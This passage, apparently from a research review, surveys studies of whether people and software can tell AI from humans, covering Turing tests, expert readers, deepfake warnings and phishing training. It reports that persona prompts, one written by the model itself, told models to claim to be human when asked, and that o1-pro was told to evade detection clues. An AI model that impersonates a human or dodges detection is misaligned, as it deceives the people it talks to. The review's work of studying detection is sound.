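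The game gave the bots several advantages. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that players had to take strict turns and write short messages against the clock. The bots had invented life stories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game. Rahimov and colleagues report that some human players also pretended to be bots, which would have lowered even a perfect judge's score. Players knew that a bot might be present, but many were probably playing for fun, so the game falls between a laboratory test and a casual encounter.

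### Newer tests in Finland and the Turing Hotel

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to struggle in Finnish. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. The judge sent each question to another participant and to GPT-5.2, saw both answers together, and had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

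In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. GPT-5.2 passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, although 36 games were too few to rule out that judges had a modest ability to detect it. The software also instructed the model to make its answers about as long as the human's, which removed length as a clue.

In explaining their verdicts, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a partner was human in 23 rounds of questioning. Only 2 of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, because the colloquial answer had usually come from GPT-5.2. Judges gave more correct verdicts than incorrect ones when they asked about supposed limits of language models, but they asked such questions in only 14% of rounds. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that judges relied on an outdated idea of what a model can do. In earlier games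 of this kind, where one human imitated another, language had been the most reliable clue.

The Turing Hotel moved the test into a group chat. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 humans and 19 AI agents into online rooms of four for three-minute conversations, then asked everyone, including the AIs, who in the room was human. The agents ran on small, freely downloadable models, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. On average, the agents' messages were more than three times as long as the humans'. The agents also sent more messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

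Human judges were 72% accurate. The paper's other figures suggest that this counts separate verdicts on each partner, but the paper compares it with the 12.5% chance of guessing the whole room correctly, which makes the judges look very skilled. Judges identified 66% of the humans, and half of the partners they called human were human. If these figures describe the same verdicts, 28% of the partners were human, and a judge who called everyone an AI would also have been right 72% of the time.

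The judges had some skill, since their answers correspond to a d′ of about 1.1. But in this case accuracy alone would not distinguish them from someone who never read the chat. Unlike judges in a three-party test, they also did not know how many humans to expect.

### Separating model, prompt, time and format

These tests differ in too many ways for their results to go on one scale. The persona prompt is the easiest factor to isolate, because Jones and Bergen assigned it at random and kept the model and everything else the same. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa-3.1's by 18. For GPT-4.5, the judges' d′ fell from 0.5 to −0.9. Researchers who ran a safety test with only the plain prompt would have concluded that people can usually spot GPT-4.5.

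Ben Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that models can appear human but may not be as good at working out how to do so. The Finnish test gives some reason to doubt that this still holds. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model in a few sentences and asked it for a suitable prompt. The model wrote instructions to use unfinished sentences, forget details, avoid lists and constant friendly approval, and claim to be human if asked. The researchers added only the rule about length. People may no longer need to know how to write a good persona to create a convincing impostor.

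Results also depend on the model. With the same persona prompt and the same groups of judges, GPT-4.5 had a win rate 17 points above LLaMa-3.1's. In Zhao and colleagues' research, people did the same task with answers from GPT-4 and later with answers from GPT-5. Their d′ fell from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human answer, and from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to find the AI answer. This suggests that newer models leave people with fewer usable clues, but the figures may not apply to conversation, because these judges read finished answers and could not ask questions.

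Temtsin and colleagues think that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. Judges in a five-minute, three-party test must divide their time between two conversations, and a chatbot can use up some of it with long answers. The 15-minute experiment modestly supports this. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt had a win rate of 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but they are similar in size, so the extra time probably helped the judges. However, the two groups took part about a year apart, and people may have learned more about AI in between.

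The time judges took can't explain most of the gap between these tests. The Finnish judges took at least half an hour and still did no better than guessing. In Temtsin and colleagues' own experiment, games took about 14 minutes on average, and their length had no effect on accuracy. However, judges decided when to stop and may have taken longest over the hardest cases, which weakens that finding.

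The effect of format is harder to measure. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, a 2024 two-party test by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, 500 participants each played one five-minute game. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. This is above the 50% standard, but 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test because judges may call almost everyone human. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, judges called the best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games but called real people human in 66%, according to *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026).

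Those two figures give a d′ of about 0.4. A judge with that sensitivity in a three-party test would pick GPT-4 over the human about 38% of the time. Changing the format would lower the model's score by about 12 percentage points even if judges became no better at telling the two apart. This calculation leaves out any benefit from seeing a human and a machine side by side, which could be large. The 12-point drop alone is far too small to explain why GPT-4-Turbo won only one game in 37 against Temtsin and colleagues' judges. Their game also had a different setting, time limit, prompt and model, and the model did not play a slang-using introvert.

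Rahimov and colleagues tested the same models in a simple Turing test and an enhanced one. In the simple test, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website talked to one partner for two minutes and received a fixed 50 cents. The enhanced test gave judges five minutes with a human and an AI at once, used a short quiz to screen out inattentive people, and paid both the judge and the human partner an extra 50 cents if the judge was right. An ordinary model could pass the simple test but failed the enhanced one. The test conditions therefore affected the result, but the researchers changed the time, format, screening and pay together, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

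### Whether paid volunteers are adversarial enough

One objection is that these judges were adversarial in name only. Jones and Bergen paid their Prolific workers a flat $13.75 for a session of about 50 minutes, regardless of accuracy. Rahimov and colleagues criticize the lack of a quiz to check that participants understood the task and of a bonus for correct answers. They take it as a sign of the problem that judges' verdicts were correct only about three-quarters of the time against ELIZA, a primitive program.

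Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this problem. If judges had guessed at random, they would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, but they picked it in 23% of games. Some of the judges who picked it had reasoned that it was too sarcastic, unhelpful or rude to be an AI, which they expected to be polite. One was completely certain that it was a confused person who did not know what to talk about.

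The ELIZA result also limits how much random clicking there could have been. If attentive judges always caught ELIZA, all its wins came from random picks. Random picks land on ELIZA half the time, so its 23% win rate means that at most 46% of games were random. If the same share of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were random, attentive judges must have picked it in about 93% of theirs to produce its overall win rate of 73%. Random clicking pulls win rates toward 50%, so it can't explain one well above that. It could, however, make judges look less skilled against weaker opponents. By the same calculation, attentive judges would have picked GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt in about 24% of their games, compared with 36% overall.

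Low effort can also cause systematic mistakes. A judge in a hurry may assume that anyone who uses slang is human, and the persona prompt tells the model to use slang. The ELIZA check can't rule this out, because ELIZA doesn't imitate a young person's casual style. A judge with more at stake might ignore the slang and ask harder questions. Jones and Bergen therefore list rewards for accuracy among the conditions researchers should test next, along with recruiting experts in AI or psychology, letting judges practice with feedback, and extending conversations to an hour or more.

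There is little evidence so far on how rewards affect judges. The enhanced test by Rahimov and colleagues offered a bonus but also made several other changes, so the bonus's effect is hard to isolate. Wellyanto and colleagues had judges choose between a friend or colleague and an AI imitating that person, and paid them only for correct answers. The judges were right in 13 of 20 games, which is not clearly better than guessing, but the rules barred personal questions that might have revealed which was the real person.

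The evidence on practice is also mixed. Jones and Bergen report that in the five-minute experiments, Prolific workers became more accurate as they played more games, even though they did not yet know which of their verdicts were right. The students showed no significant improvement. Frequent use of chatbots and knowledge of language models did not reliably improve accuracy in either group. The Prolific workers' improvement contrasts with the decline in accuracy over the session that Rahimov and colleagues cite as a sign of a flawed design.

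Before the main experiments, Jones and Bergen tested five prompts and seven models on visitors to a public website and kept the combinations that fooled people most often. The judges in the main experiments, however, had no training and at most four games to learn what to look for.

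## Experts, acquaintances and software as judges

The judges in most of these tests were students and online workers with little practice, so more skilled judges might do far better. The gap between adversarial judges and casual users is largest when measured with the best available judge. Candidates for the best judge include people who work with AI writing every day, friends of the person an AI is imitating, people with training, and software.

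### People who write with AI every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and label each as human or AI. Half of each 60-article batch came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers had to highlight their clues and write a paragraph explaining each verdict. They earned a flat $2 per article and never learned which verdicts were right.

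GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also labeled 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were barely better than guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's. On average, these five experts caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

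The experts then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the final batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues, then gave o1-pro the list and told it to write articles that would evade a reader who used those clues. By majority vote, the experts misjudged only one of the 300 articles in the five batches, an o1-pro article written without the list, which they took to be human.

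Individual experts were less reliable than the majority vote. One caught 93% of the paraphrased articles but 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. On average, a single expert caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones. If 1% of articles were AI-written, about one in seven of the articles an average expert flagged would actually be AI-written. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but in a sample that small, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

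The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", for lists of exactly three items, and for quotations in which every source talks the same way. The other readers also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word rather than the specific words that AI models overuse. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

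Five people are too few to show that using AI for writing creates this skill. People who edit or write for a living may already read more closely. Knowing the subject of a text seems to help much less. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, describes work by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an abstract in their own field.

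No comparable test of human experts on 2026 models seems to have appeared. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants made 2,318 judgments of news texts, some written by models from six families, and on average could not distinguish AI writing from human writing. A few of them could still have been as skilled as Russell and colleagues' experts. But those experts were less confident when judging text from o1-pro than from GPT-4o, so their near-perfect score may not hold for newer models.

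### Why familiarity with AI helps in some tests

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. In an online game, 397 people heard recorded conversations in English or Chinese, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, and decided whether the second speaker was human or a machine. They could not ask questions. None of the nine systems passed. Listeners took them for human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

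The systems spoke coherently and remembered what the other speaker had said. Their voices gave them away through regular rhythm, misplaced stress and a lack of "ums" and breaths. They also agreed, apologized and thanked people too much. Listeners who said they were most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who said they were least familiar.

In Jones and Bergen's text chats, by contrast, familiarity with AI did not reliably help judges. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, age was the only judge characteristic that predicted accuracy. But in the earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges who knew more about language models did better.

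Familiarity may help only while an AI makes mistakes that a familiar person can recognize, which would explain the differing results. The voice systems made many such mistakes, and the older text models probably made more than GPT-4.5 did with the persona prompt. A typical judge in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games also saw only a few short messages from each partner, while Russell and colleagues' experts could examine whole articles.

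What people use chatbots for may matter too. A survey question about how often someone uses chatbots puts a person who asks for recipes in the same group as an editor who corrects AI drafts all day. Some of the readers who did badly in Russell and colleagues' first batch used language models, but not for writing.

A third possibility is that people who know AI well are readier to say "machine", and that this difference in criterion accounts for some of the 14.6-point difference in the speech test. About two-thirds of the test recordings (288 of 430) had a machine as the second speaker, including conversations that the researchers produced with synthetic voices. If the game drew on these recordings evenly, a listener who always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group was. Hit and false alarm rates for each group would settle the question,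 but Li and colleagues compare the groups only by accuracy.

### Judges who know the person

When an AI imitates a particular person, such as a relative asking for money, the judge may know that person well. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tested how much this helps the judge tell the person from the imitation. A volunteer provided about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitations from the same small language model. The judges were seven acquaintances who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile. They saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed with replies from the five imitations, and ranked the replies by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

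The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but the strangers preferred one of the imitations. When asked whether they liked big or small cities, one volunteer chose big ones and gave a short reason. One imitation, which a stranger might find natural, expressed envy of the opportunities in big cities and concern about the competition there, and asked the question back.

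The short profile gave the strangers no information about how the volunteer writes, so the difference comes from knowledge they could not have gained by trying harder. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 12 people made the rankings, the model was far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and nobody could ask a follow-up question.

Wellyanto and colleagues used a stronger model and live conversation in their Personal Imitation Game. They built an AI to impersonate one of the authors, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to 13 years. They picked him over the AI in 13 of 20 games. In ten other games, the AI competed against a human friend who was also imitating him, and judges chose the AI seven times. In separate games without any AI, judges correctly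 distinguished a friend from another friend imitating that person in 17 of 30 rounds.

None of these rates is distinguishable from chance. The true rate behind the 13 correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, a range consistent with either no skill or considerable skill. The ban on personal questions also removed the best way for judges to identify their friends. Judges instead had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One judge who chose correctly had noticed a mention of a bachelor party in New Orleans that both men had attended. Others noticed that the AI exaggerated its target's habits, for example by using too many emojis.

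These judges knew that someone would be imitating their friend, but the researchers had not told them that an AI was involved. When the researchers asked them directly afterwards, only six of the 20 said they had suspected one. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, and there is no false alarm rate for comparison. Warning people about one kind of deception may therefore do little to make them suspicious of another.

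### Training, feedback and money

Feedback can improve ordinary judges' accuracy. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o had written the other. Participants randomly assigned to learn after every pair whether they were right averaged 65% correct. Those who got their results only at the end averaged 55%.

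Feedback seems to work largely by correcting false beliefs. Participants without feedback did much better when they found the human passage easier to read, which suggests that they took readability as a sign of a human writer. They also did worst when they were most confident. Participants with feedback still relied on readability, but less, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. How often participants used AI did not predict accuracy in either group.

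The benefits of training and natural ability can also add together. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognizers, people who score far above average on tests of face recognition and matching. The image generator StyleGAN3 made the fake faces. Without training, ordinary volunteers recruited online caught only 31% of the fakes, and their d′ was −0.5, which means fake faces looked more real to them than real ones. Super-recognizers caught 41%, with a d′ of about 0.

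Gray and colleagues then gave new groups about five minutes of training. Participants saw examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or a strange hairline, and practiced on ten faces with feedback. After training, super-recognizers caught 64% of the fakes, with a d′ of 0.7. Ordinary volunteers caught 51%, with a d′ of about −0.1, so training brought them up to the level of guessing.

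Trained participants caught more fakes partly because they were readier to call any face fake. But training also helped when participants saw a real and a fake face side by side, where that bias could not raise their scores. It raised super-recognizers from 54% to 64% correct and ordinary volunteers from 42% to 48%. Trained participants also spent longer on each face, so the training may have worked partly by making them look more carefully. Teaching people to spot particular flaws will lose its value if newer image generators stop producing those flaws.

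The effect of money is less clear. Wellyanto and colleagues paid only the winners in their games without AI, but gave participants $10 for each round with the AI whatever the outcome, and had no unpaid group. Russell and colleagues paid their experts a flat fee, and the experts' vote was still near-perfect, so high accuracy does not require a bonus. None of these experiments varied only the pay, so they do not show whether a bonus would help an ordinary judge.

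### Software as the judge

In a comparison by Hager and colleagues, GPTZero was the most accurate judge of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games, at 89%. On the same pairs of conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the original human judges had been right 55% of the time. The software could not ask its own questions, but it had no time limit and could read everything both partners had told the human judges.

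The persona prompt misled language models as well as people. It lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human judges' accuracy from 69% to 40%. It had little effect on GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in text. However, GPTZero was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. GPTZero may therefore be better at recognizing the output of modern language models than at recognizing machines in general. The best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar text during training.

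Language models have improved very quickly as judges of longer texts. In the first half of 2025, Russell and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught at most 7% of the disguised o1-pro articles, even with the experts' list of clues. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes all three of those researchers, later tested 72 models on a varied sample of documents. Accuracy at telling human from AI writing rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and mislabeled one of 9,687 human texts as AI. Newer AI writing evidently still contains clues, even if most readers can't use them.

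With speech, however, general-purpose AI models did worse than people. Li and colleagues asked nine of them to judge their recordings, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for human listeners. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 96%. The nine general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The table gives results from the different formats as d′. Where the researchers did not report d′, it was calculated from average hit and false alarm rates or with the forced-choice formula.

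| Task | Ordinary alert judges | Better judges |
|---|---|---|
| Articles by GPT-4o (Russell and colleagues) | 0.1 | Frequent AI writers: 3.2 |
| Pairs of text chats (Hager and colleagues) | 0.2 | Opus 4.6: 1.1; GPTZero: 1.8 |
| Recordings of voice systems (Li and colleagues) | 1.5 | Specially trained model: 3.6 |
| Short Czech passages (Milička and colleagues) | 0.2 | People with feedback: 0.5 |
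| Single AI-generated faces (Gray and colleagues) | −0.5 | Trained super-recognizers: 0.7 |

The best human experts are about three standard deviations better than ordinary readers at judging articles, but no group of people has yet shown a similar advantage in a live chat. Feedback and brief training help much less.

Software could also protect people who never become suspicious, because a platform or phone can run it on every message. Its usefulness then depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 documents were AI-written and Gemini 4 Carbon performed as it did for Desai and colleagues, it would flag 97 of the 100 AI-written documents and about one of the 9,900 human-written ones. Chats are harder to classify, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it judged one conversation at a time instead of a pair. If it made mistakes equally often with humans and AIs, then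 among 10,000 chat partners, 100 of them AIs, it would flag 77 of the AIs and about 2,300 humans.

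## The same fakes shown with and without a warning

Experts and detection software differ from ordinary judges in skill. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers randomly assign participants to groups of similar skill, show every group the same material and warn only some of the groups.

Showing the same fakes with and without a warning mainly measures how much the warning raises suspicion, and leaves out other differences between casual users and adversarial judges. Participants can't question a video, researchers pay them to watch it to the end, and fakes are far more common than in everyday life. Warned participants also tend to be given a task. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), for example, researchers told participants that some clips might be fake, let them replay each clip as often as they needed and asked them to explain every verdict. If such participants did better than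 unwarned viewers, motivation and extra attention could explain part of the difference.

### A deepfake of Tom Cruise

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the UK and assigned them to three groups. Everyone first watched a minute of a genuine interview with the actor Tom Cruise to learn how he looks and talks. One group then watched five more genuine clips of him. The other two groups watched four of those clips and a deepfake, a video in which AI has replaced or generated someone's face or voice. The deepfake, made by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume, always came fourth, and the researchers excluded people who had seen it before.

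Two of the groups received no warning. After the clips, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. The deepfake made no measurable difference, but the groups were too small to rule out that about 5% of viewers noticed it.

People who answered yes then pointed to the clips they meant. Both groups most often chose the second clip, which was genuine. The deepfake was the next most common choice among those who had seen it, so a few may have noticed something wrong with it. Younger people and people who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often, whether or not they had seen the deepfake.

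The researchers told the third group what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Participants then selected the clips they thought were fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45% selected more than one clip, and the rest selected a single genuine clip. In total, 78% of the warned viewers marked at least one of Cruise's genuine clips as fake.

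The 21.6% sounds worse than it is because viewers had to judge all five videos correctly. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone with 65% accuracy on individual videos would get all five right only 12% of the time. By the same reasoning, 21.6% corresponds to about 74% accuracy per video (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Among the viewers who selected a single video, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

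This strict scoring also makes it hard to say how much the warning helped. Fewer than 33% of unwarned viewers pointed to the deepfake, compared with between 22% and 67% of warned viewers, depending on how many of those who selected several clips included it. The experiment is still good evidence that unwarned viewers rarely notice a convincing fake.

The Cruise clip belongs to an older generation of fakes. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that videos from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, are harder to detect than videos from the older generative adversarial networks. Even alert viewers now have trouble with fake faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how well people recognize realistic deepfake faces, and in many of them untrained participants did little better than chance.

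In another experiment, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants came closer to casual viewing because they judged the identity of the person in a video without having to choose between "real" and "fake". Their answers, brain activity and eye movements did not reliably distinguish deepfakes from real videos. They were only 23% accurate with fakes of people they knew well, such as famous actors, so familiarity did not protect them. With 24 participants, the researchers could have missed small differences. Neither the review nor this experiment compares warned with unwarned viewers of the same new fakes, so it remains uncertain how much difference a warning makes with the best fakes of 2026.

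### Warnings that increase accusations

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) includes two experiments in which warned and unwarned viewers answered the same question, so sensitivity can be separated from criterion. In the first, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a notice above the video, which explained that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said but did not say that this video was fake.

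At the end of the survey, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine recording, whereas an ideal warning would have raised only the deepfake's rating.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers wanted a real statement that viewers might reasonably suspect of being fake. The table combines the answers about this clip with those about the deepfake from the first experiment.

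| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who called the deepfake fake | 24.2% | 35.4% |
| Viewers who called the Romney clip fake | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Without a warning, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. With a warning, d′ = z(0.354) − z(0.346) = −0.375 − (−0.396) = 0.02. The criterion falls from 0.70 to 0.39, so the warning made viewers more willing to call a video fake without making them better at telling fake videos from real ones. The exact d′ deserves little weight because the two rates come from different videos and different participants, but the first experiment, which used the same speech in both versions, supports the same conclusion.

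The false accusations also affected what people learned. The warning lowered by 14 percentage points the share of viewers who knew that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. A warning can also fail in the opposite way, when a fake keeps influencing people who have been told about it. Clark and Lewandowsky examine this problem in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*.

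### Rare fakes and distracted viewers

A warned viewer in an experiment still has advantages that a casual user lacks, including frequent fakes and time to concentrate. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva removed these advantages one at a time in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023). In each condition, 180 participants judged short, silent clips of faces and learned after every clip whether they were right. In the standard condition, half the clips were fake and viewers had no time limit. They caught 73.3% of the fakes and mistook 28.1% of the genuine clips for fakes, with an average d′ of 1.29.

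| Viewing condition | Fakes caught | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | – |
| Only 20% of clips are fake | 54.8% | Higher criterion |
| Clip lasts two seconds | 65.2% | Lower sensitivity, higher criterion |
| Blurred, compressed video | 65.5% | Lower sensitivity |
| Counting digits while watching | 67.4% | Lower sensitivity |

Rarity had the largest effect, raising the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. If sensitivity stayed exactly the same, the false alarm rate must have fallen to about 13%.

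Signal detection theory explains why this is a reasonable response. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of fakes and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 1.29 and 20% fakes, the best criterion is about 1.07, and a viewer who used it would catch only a third of the fakes. The participants moved roughly half that far. If 1% of clips were fake, the best criterion would be about 3.6, and the viewer would catch fewer than one fake in 500. Real people are unlikely to follow the formula that closely, and it ignores the stakes. But the calculation shows how someone with a fair amount of skill can miss nearly every fake just by expecting few of them.

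Even 20% is probably far above the share of fakes in an ordinary video feed. Josephs and colleagues' participants also received constant feedback, which taught them how often fakes appeared. People who trust a fake outside the laboratory may never find out, so they could underestimate how common fakes are.

Unlike rarity, distraction and poor video quality hide the clues that a video is fake, so asking a distracted viewer to be more suspicious would mostly add false alarms. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects may add up when several conditions occur together, as they would for someone glancing at a blurry clip on a bus, but they did not test combinations.

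### Phishing emails

People who send phishing emails pose as a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Researchers have tested warnings with these emails for longer than with deepfakes. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to role-play managing 50 emails. They told only half the participants that the experiment was about recognizing phishing.

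The informed participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. Unlike the deepfake warning, the information made them better at telling phishing emails from real ones, rather than just more likely to call an email phishing. *The design of phishing studies*, a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that studies which directly ask people to identify phishing may not represent how they normally behave.

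These results may differ from the deepfake results because of the evidence available. An email often contains details that a careful reader can check, such as the sender's address or the destination of a link, and the informed participants took extra time to decide. Someone who watches an unfamiliar politician for a few seconds has little to check apart from the picture and sound. If this explanation is right, a warning improves sensitivity when extra care uncovers useful clues, and otherwise mostly lowers the criterion.

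*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* also reports that people perform differently when they evaluate messages than when they decide how to respond to them. The more serious people thought the consequences were, the less willing they were to treat an email as legitimate. A detection rate from people who only label emails may therefore be a poor predictor of how they handle their own email.

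### Constant alertness at work

Many employees are under a standing warning about phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. They knew that their employer ran such tests, but not when, and they had to take a security course every year.

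The medical center randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the fifth saw only an error message. Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The yearly course had no visible effect, since employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

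The content of the email mattered much more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Overall, about one email in eight led to a click, and 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months. An attacker who keeps sending emails can therefore get most of a workforce to click, even when employees know about the danger.

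Even the group without training pages had to take the yearly course, so these figures do not compare alert employees with completely unsuspecting ones. They also do not show how many people recognized the emails as phishing, because someone who did not click may have spotted the trick, lost interest or never opened the message. Since Ho and colleagues measured only responses to simulated phishing, the 1.7 points could reflect better judgment or a general reluctance to click links, including genuine ones.

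More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier field experiment found a larger effect. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information about phishing and experience of a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share who gave away their password, but combining them brought no further benefit. The effect may have been larger because giving away a password takes more steps than clicking a link, so employees have more time to notice a problem.

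Reminders may matter more than instruction. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which employees who received phishing training did no better than those who received only emails warning them about the consequences of failing a future test. The informed participants in Parsons and colleagues' study had phishing in mind while they sorted emails. An employee who took a security course months ago may know just as much about phishing but not think of it when an email about vacation days arrives.

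### Whether the question is itself a warning

In the video experiments, the researchers asked unwarned viewers whether something was odd or whether the video was a deepfake, so the viewers never had to raise the subject of fakes themselves. Such a question can itself create suspicion, as Levine argued about lie-detection experiments.

Answers about genuine videos support the objection. More than a third of Lewis and colleagues' control group reported something out of the ordinary, and 24% of the unwarned viewers in Ternovski and colleagues' second experiment agreed that the genuine Romney clip was a deepfake. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), people watched a seven-minute educational video about viruses and were then asked, "Do you think the video has been digitally altered?" Among those who saw the genuine video, 14% said yes and 39% said they did not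 know. It is hard to believe that half of the people who watch such a video at home doubt that it is real.

When asked, viewers also showed some ability to detect the fakes. When both the face and the voice were synthetic, 54% said the video had been altered, compared with 42% when only the face was synthetic and 32% when only the voice was. If "I don't know" is counted as not calling the video altered, these rates correspond to d′ values of about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The viewers had noticed something, but without the question they might never have thought of it as a sign of a fake. Wegmann and colleagues collected these answers in 2023 using fakes with visible flaws, so the d′ values probably overstate how well people would do with newer videos.

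A question asked after a video can make people reinterpret what they remember, such as a stiff expression or a flat voice, though it cannot make them watch more closely. Ternovski and colleagues tried to limit this reinterpretation by first asking whether viewers were convinced that the politician believed what he was saying, and leaving the direct question until last. The warning had similar but smaller effects on their alternative measures.

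Lewis and colleagues' viewers were prompted and still reported no more oddities when a deepfake was present, so viewers without a prompt would presumably have done no better. But the question was vague. Something "out of the ordinary" could be a strange remark or an unusual haircut, and a few of the third of viewers who gave such answers could have spotted the fake. The possible 5% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on how many people this deepfake made suspicious than as proof that nobody noticed.

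The choice of participants may also make the public look more vigilant than it is. Lewis and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, a common way to remove careless answers from surveys. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) argues against this practice in phishing research, where carelessness is part of what researchers need to measure. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* points out that participants in a laboratory experiment are not in their normal work situation, even if they do not know its purpose.

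Like most lie-detection experiments, the video experiments also don't let participants check outside sources, for example by looking up who posted a strange clip of Tom Cruise. So they may understate how often suspicious people find the right answer, although they probably overstate how often people become suspicious in the first place.

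## People who do not know they may be talking to an AI

The video experiments measured only what people noticed, because viewers cannot question a video. In a conversation, people can ask questions, including whether their partner is human. Several studies show what people ask when nobody has told them that an AI might be answering.

### A week of messages from a hidden AI

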